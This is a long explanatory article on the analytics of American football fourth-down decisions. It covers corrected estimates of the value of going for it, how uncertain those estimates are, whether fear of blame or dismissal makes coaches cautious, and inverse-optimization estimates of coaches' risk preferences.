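Matching teams on the recorded variables had made this problem worse by widening the differences that the data didn't record. A team that went for it when its recorded situation made an attempt unlikely usually had some unrecorded reason, often that it needed only a few inches. Among teams with low propensity scores, those that went for it were more than half a yard closer than those that kicked.

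Lopez repeated the matching study on the 2017 to 2019 seasons, first with the rounded distances and then with the true ones.

| | Gain in win probability per play from going for it | 95% interval | Wins per team per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded distance | 3.8 points | 2.6 to 4.9 | 0.35 |
| True distance | 2.2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.22 |

The estimated benefit fell by about 40 percent once the analysis included one fact that coaches had always been able to see. Accounting for other unrecorded facts, such as injuries or the planned play, might reduce it further or restore some of it. The interval for the corrected figure still excludes zero, so on this evidence teams were too cautious, but less so than Yam and Lopez had estimated.

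The true distance also changes what a kick suggests about a coach's motives. On Romer's fourth and 1, the average success rate of 64 percent implied that a coach who kicked was weighing losses 2.8 times as heavily as gains. If the coach faces a long yard, with a 55 percent chance of success, that weight falls to about 1.9. Kicking is still the worse choice, but a less unusual attitude to risk would explain it. Coaches also kick about half the time on plays recorded as the same, and some of that apparent inconsistency is a sensible response to differences in distance.

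### Adams's reply to Romer

Christopher Adams of the US Federal Trade Commission disputed Romer's result in a paper he wrote in 2006 and presented at the 2008 American Economic Association meeting. He accepted Romer's values for field positions and kicks, and challenged only the success rates.

Adams estimated these rates in three ways. His estimates from real attempts and from 535 attempts simulated in the video game *Madden NFL 07* both roughly matched Romer's figures. In the least favourable version of the simulation, with the defense packed close to the line for short yardage, success rates were up to eight percentage points lower than on third down, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

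His third method gave a very different answer. He modelled each play as a game in which the offense chooses a run or a pass and the defense prepares for either. A successful pass gains 15 yards, and a successful run gains exactly the distance needed. Since a long gain matters relatively less on fourth down, the defense can concentrate on stopping the run. The offense adjusts too, and Romer had expected the two adjustments to roughly cancel out. Adams used third-down data to estimate how both sides would adjust, and found that the offense did much worse.

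Consider fourth and 4 on a team's own 25-yard line. In Adams's summary of Romer's values, success is worth about 1 point, failure costs 3.3, and a punt costs 1.3. At the third-down success rate of about 50 percent, going for it comes to

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3.3 = −1.15 points,

which is about as good as punting. Adams's model puts the success rate between 18 and 27 percent. At 22 percent, going for it comes to about −2.4 points, and the punt is clearly right.

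If the model is correct, coaches are right to punt in their own half. But it rests on assumptions that Adams himself calls arbitrary, and near a team's own goal line it produces success rates slightly below zero, which he treats as zero. A model that gives impossible answers in one part of the field doesn't deserve much trust nearby. It also implies that success should drop sharply from third down to fourth, and Brill and Wyner found almost no drop on fourth and 5. (Most of the attempts they counted were probably not from deep in a team's own half, so the comparison isn't decisive there.)

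Adams's model also supports only some of the coaches' choices. Near midfield and close to the opponent's goal line, teams still went for it less often than is optimal in the model.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Even unbiased data would contain less information than the number of plays suggests. Brill and colleagues' win-probability model uses 229,635 first-down plays, but these come from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. If a team wins because of a lucky bounce, every one of its plays is recorded as part of a win.

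To find out how much this matters, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, invented a form of football simple enough to solve exactly. The ball starts in the middle of a field four steps long and moves one step left or right at random on each play. Reaching either end scores a point for one of the teams, and the game ends after 56 plays. Since they knew the true win probability in every situation, they could test how well a standard machine-learning model estimated it from simulated games. Because plays in the same game share a result, the effective amount of data was only about half of what they had simulated. Intervals around the estimates had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

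By comparison, the advantage of going for it on Romer's fourth and 1 is 2.4 points. But the errors in the estimates for two options in the same situation may partly cancel, so it's better to measure the uncertainty about the decision itself. In *Analytics, have some humility*, Brill and colleagues do this by bootstrapping. They built 101 datasets by drawing games at random from the record, allowing repeats, then drawing possessions from those games in the same way. They fitted a complete fourth-down model to each dataset and counted how many models agreed on the best choice.

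When the New England Patriots faced a fourth and 3 in 2023, going for it had an estimated advantage of 1.1 points, but the field goal came out ahead in 44 percent of the models. The 90 percent interval for going for it ran from 4 points worse than kicking to 5 points better, so a coach should not be criticised for kicking there.

Brill and colleagues call a recommendation confident when at least 83 percent of their models give the same best choice. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48 percent met that standard. In another 27 percent, fewer than two-thirds of the models gave the same choice. Recommendations were usually confident when the estimated advantage was large, but it was below 4 points for 87 percent of decisions.

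This uncertainty makes individual decisions defensible, but it doesn't explain why coaches nearly always err toward kicking. If the calculations were just noisy, they would wrongly favor kicking about as often as going for it. Brill and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the better choice could be identified with confidence. Coaches kicked 91 percent of the time when kicking was better, but went for it only 49 percent of the time when that was better.

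Part of that difference may still be the analysts' fault. Bootstrapping measures the error from limited data, but it can't detect a flaw that all 101 models share, and all of them use distances in whole yards. Some of the coaches who kicked on fourth and 1, when going for it was the confident recommendation, must have needed nearly two yards. But the models do account for the strength of the teams, the kicker and the punter, so coaches have less reason to object that their team isn't average than they did with the 4th Down Bot.

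### Which recommendations survive

The recommendations that hold up best are those with a lot of room for error. On fourth and goal from the 2-yard line early in a game, Romer estimates a success rate of 45 percent, when only 18 percent is needed to justify going for it. No correction comes close to closing that gap. Even Adams's model, the most favourable to coaches, gives a success rate of 39 to 65 percent with two yards to gain in that part of the field.

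The case for going for it on fourth and 1 in the opponent's half also mostly holds up. With Lopez's 55 percent conversion rate for a long yard, going for it still beats a punt by about 1.5 percentage points of win probability under Romer's values. A backup quarterback or an injured lineman could reverse such a small advantage on some days, but not on most.

On fourth and 4 from its own 25-yard line, a team needs a success rate of about 47 percent for going for it to break even, and the estimated rate is about 50 percent. Ordinary differences between teams can erase that margin. By Brill and Wyner's estimates, a two-touchdown underdog succeeds about four percentage points less often on fourth and 5 than an evenly matched team. The Seattle Seahawks are a current example of justified caution. According to *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, from the football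 data company PFF, they have the fewest fourth-down attempts since 2021, yet their choices agree with the company's model. A coach who punts from his own 25 may therefore be right, and the punt is not evidence that he made a mistake or feared being fired.

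## Job security and blame as motives for caution

Some kicks still look wrong after every correction to the calculations, such as the field goals from the 2-yard line. Coaches may know this and kick anyway, because a failed attempt can hurt a coach more than it hurts the team. The usual explanation is blame. People blame the coach when a team goes for it, fails and loses, but Ruscio and Guiliano argue that fans and reporters blame the players when a team kicks and loses. A coach could therefore lose slightly more games by kicking and still be better off.

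Coaches sometimes mention the fear of blame themselves. Late in the 2007 season, Brian Billick's Baltimore Ravens were three points behind with seconds left, facing fourth and goal against a Miami team that had lost all 13 of its games. Billick chose to kick a field goal to force overtime, and the Ravens lost. According to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction*, he said afterwards that he could imagine "what the critique would have been" if he had gone for the win and failed. The Ravens fired him later that month.

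That is an unusually candid answer, but the kick may have been right anyway. Overtime is roughly an even contest, so going for it helped the Ravens only if the chance of success was above about 50 percent. Romer estimates that chance at 62 percent from the 1-yard line and 45 percent from the 2. A coach can worry about critics and still do what is best for the team, so admitting the worry doesn't show that it changed his decision.

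Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions, one of the boldest coaches in the league, thinks the fear of losing their jobs holds other coaches back. When a fourth-down attempt fails, he said in SideLion Report's *Analytics fully back how aggressive Dan Campbell is on fourth down*, "we're moving to the next house". He was still answering critics even though his team had converted 22 of its 33 attempts that regular season.

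### Whose blame coaches fear

Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, a book about statistics in baseball, set out the career explanation for coaches' caution at length in ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve* in 2006. He reached it by ruling out other explanations. Romer's paper had been public for more than four years, and the analytically minded people Lewis spoke to in NFL front offices hadn't found a serious flaw in it. He also didn't think the argument was too hard for coaches, who spend long hours on film, schemes and salary caps. He thought they would have followed Romer's advice unless they had a good reason not to.

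So whom are they afraid of? Lewis doubted that it was the fans, who are usually yelling for the team to go for it, or the owners, who mostly want to win. He took reporters more seriously but noticed that coaches tend to hold them in contempt. That left other coaches. A head coach who loses his job often finds the next one on another coach's staff, and going for it far more often than anyone else amounts to calling the rest of the profession stupid. If it fails, they accuse him of malpractice. If it works, he is a gambler. Lewis compared coaches to fund managers who avoid large investments that would set them apart from their peers. (Bill Cowher, then coaching the Pittsburgh Steelers, had joked that if coaches listened to the professor, "we may be all looking for professor jobs".)

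The argument is weakest where it rules out error. A coach can work hard and understand football well without knowing how often teams succeed on fourth and 1, which was Romer's point about experts whose main skills lie elsewhere. Lewis's account of the audience is also hard to reconcile with the case of Billick, who seems to have been thinking about the next day's press conference.

### How much blame it takes

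It takes surprisingly little blame to justify a punt. On Romer's fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, the chance of winning is 51 percent after a punt, 57 after a successful attempt and 47 after a failed one. Going for it is 2.4 percentage points better on average, but 19.1 percent of the time the team fails and then loses. If b is the extra blame for such a loss, as a share of the value of a win, the coach should punt once b exceeds

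0.024 / 0.191 = 0.126,

or about an eighth. Suppose that one more win lowers a coach's chance of dismissal by 8 percentage points. A coach who cared only about staying employed would then punt if he thought that losing after a failed attempt raised that chance by a single point more than losing after a punt. Lewis's version needs even less. If other coaches resent every attempt, including the successful ones, a penalty of 0.024 per attempt is enough, or about a fortieth of a win.

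But this leaves out the credit a coach gets when an attempt succeeds and the team wins. That happens 36 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.57), nearly twice as often as a failed attempt followed by a loss, so blame discourages the attempt only if it is nearly twice as large as the credit. If a coach gets half as much credit as blame, the blame, b, has to reach almost three times the value of a win before punting becomes the better choice.

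It also leaves out blame for punting. The team loses 49 percent of the time after a punt, so if each of those losses brings even 40 percent as much blame as a loss after a failed attempt, the motive to punt disappears. The career explanation therefore works only if coaches are blamed heavily for losses after failed attempts, and much more than for losses after punts.

People sometimes blame coaches for conventional choices. In 2015 Mike Pettine's Cleveland Browns were four points behind Cincinnati early in the second half when he punted on fourth down with inches to go. The punt went 28 yards and the Browns lost 31–10. VICE Sports later suggested that a different choice on that play might have saved his job. *Detroit Lions coordinators explain hotly debated late-game decisions against Bears* (Rogers, 2026) describes two complaints about Campbell's assistants that had nothing to do with a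 fourth-down gamble. Critics faulted two of them for not giving the ball to their best runner often enough and for sending only three players after the quarterback on the winning touchdown.

A fixed amount of blame also doesn't easily explain which kicks coaches chose. Applying the same method to Romer's figures for an even game at an early stage gives a break-even b of about 0.12 for a field goal from the 2-yard line and about 0.28 for one from the 1. Teams kicked every time from the 2 and about half the time on the fourth and 1, where the figure is 0.126. For a fixed amount of blame to explain both, roughly half of all coaches would need a b between 0.12 and 0.126. The sample is small and the true distances vary, so this doesn't rule out a fixed amount, but blame more likely differs from play to play. Passing up three nearly certain points may look worse than passing up a punt. However,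 if blame can take a new value for every situation, it can fit almost any pattern of kicks, so the explanation needs evidence other than the kicks themselves.

### Threatened coaches in college football

If fear of dismissal drives coaches' decisions, coaches at greater risk of losing their jobs should behave differently. Mark Owens and Michael Roach tested this on college head coaches in *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*. They used historical data to build one model of which coaches lose their jobs after a season and another of which coaches win promotion. Both models use only information available before the season begins, so each coach starts the year with one score for the risk of dismissal and another for the chance of promotion. Owens and Roach then related these scores, along with other data, to the coach's fourth-down attempts.

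They had good reason to measure job security before the season. A run of defeats endangers a coach's job, but it also means the team is often behind, which makes going for it more attractive. A measure taken in November would mix the effect of job insecurity with the effect of being behind.

Owens and Roach found that threatened coaches went for it less often and promotable ones more often. They also concluded that the less secure coaches were more likely to make choices that hurt their teams' chances of winning. Without that second finding, fewer attempts could just mean that threatened coaches had fewer good opportunities.

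The promotion result is harder to predict from blame alone, because a coach whom other schools want to hire also has a reputation to lose. Perhaps failure does him little harm, since he can stay where he is, while a striking win could bring an offer. Credit would then be unusually valuable to him, and on a play like Romer's fourth and 1 he is nearly twice as likely to earn credit as blame.

Weak teams could produce some of the same pattern. A coach about to lose his job often has a poor team, and poor teams succeed less often on fourth down, so a coach who knows this should kick more. Roach said in MTSU News' *'MTSU On the Record' guest considers coaches' options in 4th-down conversion study* (2020) that coaches are too conservative "even accounting for distance and game score", but neither distance nor score shows how good an offensive line is. This problem seems small in the NFL, because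 Brill and Wyner estimate that even heavy underdogs succeed only slightly less often, and Brill and colleagues found that coaches barely respond to the point spread. The gaps between college teams are much wider, so team strength could matter more there.

A more awkward possibility is that some coaches are simply worse at these decisions. They would kick too often and lose more games, which would put their jobs at risk. Caution and job insecurity would then go together even if none of these coaches acted out of fear.

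*Rational Irrationality in Professional Football*, a guest post on The Sports Economist, replied to Lewis by comparing coaches' records between 1997 and late 2006. The coaches most likely to go for it on fourth down were established winners, including Bill Belichick and Bill Cowher, and the least likely were new to the job. The writer took this as a sign that reputation protects bold coaches but conceded that boldness might have made them winners. To separate the two explanations, the writer proposed following the same coach as his job security changes.

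Two cases suggest that job security may make coaches bolder. The book *Scorecasting* argues that Belichick's three Super Bowl wins with the New England Patriots freed him to take risks he had seldom taken during his earlier, unsuccessful spell in Cleveland, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*. Sean Payton, one of the cautious newcomers in 2006, later won a Super Bowl and is the coach who followed the model against New England. But both men also had years to learn, and the rest of the league grew bolder during Payton's career too.

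Stress is even harder to separate from career motives. A frightened coach might fall back on habit without weighing his options, and so kick more often. A coach who calmly decided to avoid blame would kick just as often, but only the frightened coach would be making a mistake.

A cleaner test would use changes in job security that have little to do with football. Avery, Cadman and Cassar (2016) found in *Academics vs. Athletics* that college coaches are significantly less likely to lose their jobs when their players' academic record improves. If a coach becomes bolder after his players' grades go up, it is probably not because his team got better at football.

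Even a clean result would explain only the difference between threatened and secure coaches, but Roach says coaches in general are too conservative. If the most secure coaches also kick too often, fear of dismissal can't explain it, although the fear of offending other coaches that Lewis describes still might.

### Conflicting evidence from the professional league

In the NFL, job security seems to have the opposite effect. Slade and Tolhurst (2018), in *Job Security and Risk‐Taking*, found that head coaches with more job security took fewer risks. They had expected something like this from a theoretical model in which people with moderate job security become more cautious as it increases, while people with very high or very low security are closer to risk-neutral. A coach who is almost certain to be fired has little to lose. He has more to lose as his job becomes more secure, until it is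 so secure that one failure can't threaten it.

A curve of that shape could reconcile the two studies. Caution peaks at a middle level of job security, so more security makes coaches below that level more cautious and coaches above it bolder. Perhaps most NFL coaches are below it and most college coaches are above it. But then the career explanation can fit a result in either direction, so neither result tests it very severely. Both studies do count against the idea that coaches merely misjudge the odds, because in that case job security should make no difference.

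Alternatively, one of the results may be wrong. Coaches with insecure jobs tend to have teams that are behind, and teams that are behind take more risks. An analysis that did not fully adjust for this would make these coaches look bold, as they do in the NFL study. The same flaw would have hidden the college result rather than produced it, so the college result deserves a little more trust, at least on this point.

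Basketball offers some evidence that job insecurity changes decisions. Cohen, Levy and Sasson, in *Termination Risk and Agency Problems*, predicted that professional coaches at higher risk of dismissal would play first-year players less, and their data supported this. Their reasoning doesn't apply to fourth down, though. Developing a first-year player helps the team later, possibly under the next coach, whereas a fourth-down attempt can help win the current game, which a coach at risk of dismissal should especially want to do.

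Other researchers have looked for concern about reputation within a single game. *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* (Lehman, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) examines 22,603 NFL fourth downs from the 2000 to 2005 seasons. Teams trailing by up to about three touchdowns went for it more often as time ran out, as a team trying to win would, but teams further behind went for it less often. Vanderbilt University's summary of the study, *Going for It*, attributes this decline to "saving face".

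A hopelessly beaten team gives up almost nothing by gambling, so a coach who stops gambling must be after something besides winning, or have stopped thinking about the decision. He may want to protect his reputation, get the game over with, or keep his best players from getting hurt. Lehman and colleagues suggest that he may also be sticking to routine because people under threat become rigid. They describe a 2000 game in which the New Orleans Saints, trailing throughout the second half, went for it on only one of four fourth downs before the last two minutes, and they say it is unclear whether the Saints were being rigid or avoiding embarrassment. Even if a coach protects his reputation when the game is already lost, he might not do so in a close game, where caution would lower his chance of winning by a few percentage points.

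*Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* (Roach and Owens, 2024) reports that NFL coaches react to the results of their earlier fourth downs in the same game, and more to failures than to successes. Coaches make worse decisions after a failure, and this pattern looks more like an error than a hidden objective. Roach and Owens think that recent events are too vivid in coaches' minds and that coaches believe in momentum, for which Romer had found no evidence.

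Blame could also be involved, since a second failed gamble in the same game may look much worse than the first. The effect comes mainly from coaches with a background in coaching offense, who Roach and Owens suggest are more involved in the details of the play and perhaps more accountable for them. If the effect is due to their involvement, a recent failure is probably distorting their judgement, but if it is due to their accountability, they may have judged the odds correctly and be protecting themselves.

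### Whether coaches are right about the blame

Suppose a coach punts to keep his job, but punting doesn't make his job any safer. He has a hidden objective, and he is also making a mistake, because a false belief led him to a choice that serves that objective badly. Job security can explain a coach's caution without any mistake only if coaches are roughly right about what gets them fired.

They are right that failed gambles attract criticism. In 2009 Belichick went for it on fourth and 2 from his own 28-yard line with about two minutes left, failed, and lost to the Indianapolis Colts. Lehman and colleagues recount that commentators talked about it for days. Campbell also draws criticism for his gambles. Detroit Jock City's *Jahmyr Gibbs has the perfect response to Dan Campbell's wild fourth-and-1 call* (2026) was about an attempt late in a game and deep in the Lions' own territory. A month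 later, Detroit Jock City's *Dan Campbell defends another controversial decision after Thanksgiving blunder* (2026) appeared under the line "When will he learn?"

Criticism does not always lead to dismissal, however. Belichick kept his job, and Campbell has kept his so far, while Billick and Pettine kicked and lost theirs. Four cases prove little, especially since the bold coaches who last are mostly the ones who win. An owner might be much less patient with a bold coach who had a mediocre record. Jets X-Factor's *How much will the New York Jets attempt to emulate the Detroit* applies this argument to the Jets' owner, Woody Johnson, and suggests that a new coach would be unlikely to risk his job for analytics unless he expected Johnson to back him.

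There doesn't seem to be a study of whether failed fourth downs raise a coach's chance of dismissal after accounting for his wins and losses, which would be the most useful evidence. Researchers have mostly studied dismissals more broadly. In *Race and Coaching Hierarchy*, Farnell, Berri and colleagues (2021) found that NFL teams are more likely to fire older coaches and coaches who perform poorly. The second finding suggests that coaches who kick too often hurt their own prospects, though probably only slightly, since the kicks lose them about one win every three seasons.

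The missing study would be hard to do. Suppose that boldness raised a coach's annual risk of dismissal from 20 percent to 25 percent, which any coach would care about. A researcher would need about 2,200 coach-seasons, split evenly between bold and cautious coaches, to have the usual four-in-five chance of detecting that effect at the 5 percent significance level. With 32 teams, it would take nearly seventy years to collect that much data.

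If researchers would need that long, coaches can't have learned the answer from experience either. They have a few memorable firings and a lot of press commentary to go on, and these are poor guides to an effect of a few percentage points. They might be badly overestimating the danger, or they might be right, because they know owners personally and hear things that never become public. As long as nearly every coach kicks, nobody sees what would happen to an ordinary coach who didn't.

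Lewis's version is harder to check than the others. If the penalty for boldness is that other coaches won't hire a bold coach later, it won't show up in data on firings. A researcher would have to compare what happens to bold and cautious coaches with similar win-loss records after they lose their jobs.

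## Estimating the risk preferences that would make coaches' choices optimal

Some researchers use inverse optimization to work out what a coach would have to want for his or her choices to be the best ones. The method starts with decisions and finds an objective that makes them optimal, or close to it, whereas ordinary optimization starts with an objective and finds the best decision (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). It has also been used to infer what travellers want when they choose a route and what doctors want from a course of treatment.

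### Working back from a choice

Suppose a coach facing Romer's plays multiplies any possible fall in win probability by a weight w and chooses optimally given that weight. If he punts on the fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, w must be at least 2.8. If he goes for it on fourth and goal from the 1-yard line, w must be below 8.6. If he also kicks a field goal from the 2, the lower limit rises to 3.7, so w is between 3.7 and 8.6.

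More decisions of the same kind wouldn't narrow the estimate of w. A coach who punts a hundred times on that fourth and 1 has still shown only that his w is at least 2.8. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) makes this point about a standard class of optimization problems, where many objectives explain the same decision and seeing it again rules out none of them.

Real choices are also less consistent than this, and no single weight fits what teams did on Romer's plays. Chan and colleagues distinguish classical methods, which look for an objective that makes every observed decision exactly optimal, from data-driven methods, which look for the objective with the smallest misfit, as measured by a formula called a loss function.

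Suppose one coach kicks nine times from the 2 and goes for it four times on the fourth and 1. Any weight on losses above 3.7 explains the nine kicks, and any weight below 2.8 explains the other four decisions. An analyst who chooses the weight that leaves the fewest decisions unexplained will conclude that this coach weights losses by more than 3.7 and that the other four decisions were noise. But the nine kicks could just as well be the mistakes. This method can detect only occasional errors, because an error that a coach makes nearly every time changes the estimate of what he wants.

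### The fear of losing points on kickoffs

An early attempt to estimate coaches' attitudes to risk used kickoffs instead of fourth downs. According to Hough's Wall Street Journal column *What NFL Coaches and Investors Have In Common* (2011), John Urschel, then a graduate student, watched all 267 games of the 2009 season and took notes on 2,592 kickoffs. He analysed the kickoffs with Jun Zhuang of the University at Buffalo.

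A kickoff involves two risky decisions. The kicking team usually kicks the ball deep, but it can try an onside kick, a short kick that it may recover itself once the ball has travelled ten yards. If a deep kick reaches the end zone behind the receiving team's goal line, the receiving team can take a touchback, which at the time meant starting safely from its own 20-yard line. It can instead run the ball out and hope to get further.

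There is only very weak evidence that coaches gave up points by choosing regular kickoffs over surprise onside kicks. On the possession that followed, the receiving team averaged 0.88 points after a surprise onside kick and 1.39 after a regular kickoff. But onside kicks of every kind made up only 2 percent of kickoffs, or about 50 in the whole season. Urschel and Zhuang (2011), in *Are NFL Coaches Risk and Loss Averse?*, report a p-value of 0.68 for the comparison. If the two kicks were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time.

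Running the ball out of the end zone also beat the safe option, a touchback, by about six yards on average, although the returning team lost a fumble 2 percent of the time. Teams were much more willing to take this risk, running the ball out about three times for every two touchbacks.

This combination is hard to explain with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person attaches a value to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest average value. Someone who dislikes risk values each additional point less than the last, so they should be cautious about both decisions. Urschel and Zhuang instead used prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss can hurt more than an equal gain pleases. A failed onside kick can feel like a loss because it gives the opponent good field position.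 A team deciding whether to run out of the end zone has the ball either way, so it is mostly choosing between gains.

The estimated coefficients are 0.66 for risk aversion and 1.55 for loss aversion. In the usual form of the theory, a gain of x points is worth x^0.66 and a loss of x points is worth −1.55 × x^0.66. Gaining seven points is therefore worth only 1.75 times as much to the coach as gaining three, and the coach would need a 61 percent chance of winning to accept a bet with equal stakes.

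Urschel and Zhuang call this aversion modest, and it is probably too weak to justify the kick on Romer's fourth and 1. If we apply the same coefficients to win probability instead of points, the 64 percent chance of gaining 6 percentage points and the 36 percent chance of losing 4 come to

0.64 × 6^0.66 = 2.09 for the possible gain, and

0.36 × 1.55 × 4^0.66 = 1.39 for the possible loss.

This coach would go for it. On a long yard, where Lopez's success rate is only 55 percent, the figures are 1.79 and 1.74, so a slightly more loss-averse coach would punt. Preferences estimated from points scored after kickoffs may not carry over to win probability on fourth down, but if they do, they can justify coaches' choices only when the decision is close.

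The estimates may also partly reflect coaches' mistakes. A coach who underestimates how often a surprise onside kick works will avoid it even if he has no special dislike of losses, and the fitted loss aversion will be too high. Zhuang and Urschel suspected this, and in a passage that Hough quotes, they attribute coaches' departures from the best choice partly to risk preferences and partly to "imperfect optimization". Hough adds that players make some of these decisions themselves, including whether to take a touchback.

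### Forecast errors and risk premiums

Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, tried to weigh risk aversion against errors in processing information as explanations for coaches' fourth-down choices. Using play-by-play records from the 2002 to 2013 seasons, they generally confirmed Romer's finding that coaches were maximizing neither expected points nor wins. They then estimated forecast errors for points and wins, along with the related risk premiums, and used logistic regression to estimate how different circumstances affected the decision to go for it. They found strong indications that risk aversion, rather than errors in processing information, accounts for a substantial part of the gap between coaches' choices and the calculated best ones.

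A risk premium is what someone gives up, on average, in exchange for safety. A homeowner who pays $1,000 to insure against an average loss of $700 gives up a risk premium of $300. On Romer's fourth and 1, punting lowers the chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. If the coach knows this, those points are a risk premium. If he wants only to win, he must be underestimating a fourth-down attempt's chance of success by at least 24 percentage points. Risk aversion is the better explanation if a 2.4-point premium seems plausible and a 24-point error doesn't.

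But play-by-play records show only what coaches did and what happened next, not what they believed. A coach who always underestimates his chances leaves the same record as one who knows them and always accepts a worse average result for safety. Goff and Locke conclude only that risk aversion "likely" explains a substantial part of the gap, so error could explain the rest. They still go further than Romer, who left both explanations open.

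### Judging a play by one of its worse outcomes

The most detailed attempt is by Sandholtz and colleagues, who published the final version in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in December 2024. They used public records of the 2014 to 2022 seasons and modelled the game as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Such a model has four parts:

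- The states are the possible situations, which here consist of which team has the ball, the down, the field position in ten-yard bands, and the yards to go. Scores are states too.
- The actions on fourth down are going for it, kicking a field goal and punting.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Sandholtz and colleagues estimated them from how often this had happened.
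- The rewards are the points, with 6.95 for a touchdown (six plus the average gain from the extra try), 3 for a field goal and −2 for giving up a safety.

In the model, the coach chooses only what to do on the current fourth down. After that, both teams play like the league average, so every state that could follow has a known value in expected points. Each action has a range of possible values, each equal to the points scored on the play plus the expected points from the resulting state.

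An analyst like Romer would choose the action with the highest average. Sandholtz and colleagues assume instead that a coach looks at one quantile of the range. The quantile at τ (the Greek letter tau) is the value that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest, so a coach with a τ of 0.3 judges each action by a result about 30 percent of the way up from the bottom. He chooses the action for which

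Q_τ(points scored now + expected points afterwards)

is highest, where Q_τ stands for that quantile. A low τ means caution.

Their main example is fourth and 4 at the 38-yard line, where all three actions are reasonable. Punting is best at low quantiles, a field goal at somewhat higher ones, and going for it above that. The rough figures below illustrate why, using values that follow Romer's estimates of what field position is worth and assumed success rates.

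| Action | If it fails | If it works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Field goal, 60% chance | −1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Go for it, 50% chance | −1.3 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

At τ = 0.3, the coach compares 0 for the punt with −1.7 for the field goal and −1.3 for going for it, so he punts. At τ = 0.45, the field goal counts as a success but going for it still counts as a failure, so he kicks the field goal. At τ = 0.6, both count as successes, and he goes for it because its value of 2.9 is higher than the field goal's 2.4.

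This is a strange way to make decisions. The coach with a τ of 0.3 would still punt if a successful attempt were worth 20 points, because he ignores outcomes above the 30th percentile. Sandholtz and colleagues accept that their objective almost certainly doesn't describe any coach perfectly. They chose it because it is simple and easy to interpret as a level of risk. They apply the quantile only to the next state because applying it to the rest of the game would mean assuming that coaches are equally cautious in every later decision.

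To estimate τ, they try values from 0 to 1, work out the best action in each state, and calculate the share of real decisions that differ:

loss = decisions that differ from the τ-optimal action / all decisions

The estimate is the τ with the smallest loss. Every mismatch counts the same, so a field goal from the 2-yard line, which gives up about three percentage points of win probability, adds no more to the loss than a punt when the options were nearly equal.

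Some game states had so few fourth-down attempts that the first estimates favored going for it in isolated patches of the field for no sensible reason. To correct this, Sandholtz and colleagues added third-down plays, as Romer had, and required the values to change smoothly with field position and distance.

### How cautious coaches look

The states leave out the score and the time remaining, so Sandholtz and colleagues divided the fourth downs into twenty bands by the team's win probability and estimated τ separately in each. For comparison, they also estimated the τ that would best reproduce the recommendations of Ben Baldwin's win-probability model.

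In nearly every band, coaches had a lower τ than Baldwin's model, which means they were more cautious. Their τ was higher in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, although this difference faded once a team was very likely to win. The gap between coaches and the model was widest for teams in their own half that were likely to lose. In the opponent's half, coaches with less than a 5 percent chance of winning had about the same τ as the model.

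Coaches were also much bolder in the fourth quarter than in the first three when their team's chance of winning was below 20 percent. Otherwise the quarter made almost no difference. A fixed dislike of risk doesn't explain this very well, because the win probabilities are similar and only the time left differs. But some of the effect may come from measuring value in expected points. A team that is ten points behind with five minutes left needs the ball far more than average field-position values suggest, so a coach who is simply trying to win will look risk-seeking on this scale.

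The estimated τ rose over the nine seasons in both halves of the field and at every level of win probability, and it rose more in the opponent's half.

Sandholtz and colleagues then compared individual coaches who had made at least 25 decisions in each half of the field. Coaches were much alike in their own half, where none had a central estimate above that of a policy that maximizes expected points. They differed much more in the opponent's half. When their teams were probably losing, about half of the coaches were bolder there than that policy, and the estimates for Matt Nagy, Jay Gruden, Mike McCarthy and Doug Pederson were even higher than the one for Baldwin's model. *Risk it or kick it?*, a news release from Brigham Young University, where Sandholtz teaches, ranks Nick Sirianni of the Philadelphia Eagles as the sixth-riskiest of 85 coaches and puts Andy Reid of the Kansas City Chiefs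 in the middle.

Sandholtz interprets τ as reflecting more than a coach's personality. He told BYU that coaches also think about their reputation and how owners, managers and fans see them, and that the model accounts for this "through coach-specific risk parameters". So a coach who fears being fired and a coach who hates watching a lead shrink can get the same low τ. We can't tell from the estimate whether coaches are protecting their careers, because it combines that motive with others.

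Bolder coaches also did somewhat better. After adjusting for team strength and half of the field, Sandholtz and colleagues found that an increase of 0.1 in τ was associated with about 0.08 more expected points gained per fourth-down play. Their regression explained only 6 percent of the variation. Coaches may also be bolder because their teams are good at short-yardage plays, which a general rating of team strength would miss.

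### Many preferences fit the same choices

In the fourth-and-4 example, a coach who punts could have any τ below 0.40. With real data, a range of τ values also often leads to exactly the same decisions, because each half of the field has only about fifty fourth-down states and essentially two sensible actions in each. Sandholtz and colleagues use the middle of the range as their estimate.

Risk preferences are hardest to estimate at the extremes. Once a coach punts every time, greater caution can't change his choices, so two coaches who always punt may differ greatly in how much they dislike risk. Sandholtz and colleagues therefore restricted their estimates to values between 0.2 and 0.8. They also re-estimated everything on 200 resampled sets of games. The intervals for individual coaches were wider than those for Baldwin's model, partly because so many coaches fall where the data can't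 distinguish one τ from another.

A coach might have one attitude to risk in some parts of the field and another elsewhere, so Sandholtz and colleagues considered dividing the 99 fourth-down states into regions, each with its own risk preference, τ. There are about 2^99 ways to divide the states into just two regions. Of the 344 plausible divisions they tried, splitting the field at the 40-yard line and splitting it at midfield were practically tied, each leaving 15.0 percent of decisions unexplained. They chose midfield because it is easier to interpret. The separate attitudes for the two halves of the field are therefore part of the model's design, and the data would have supported a boundary ten yards away about as well.

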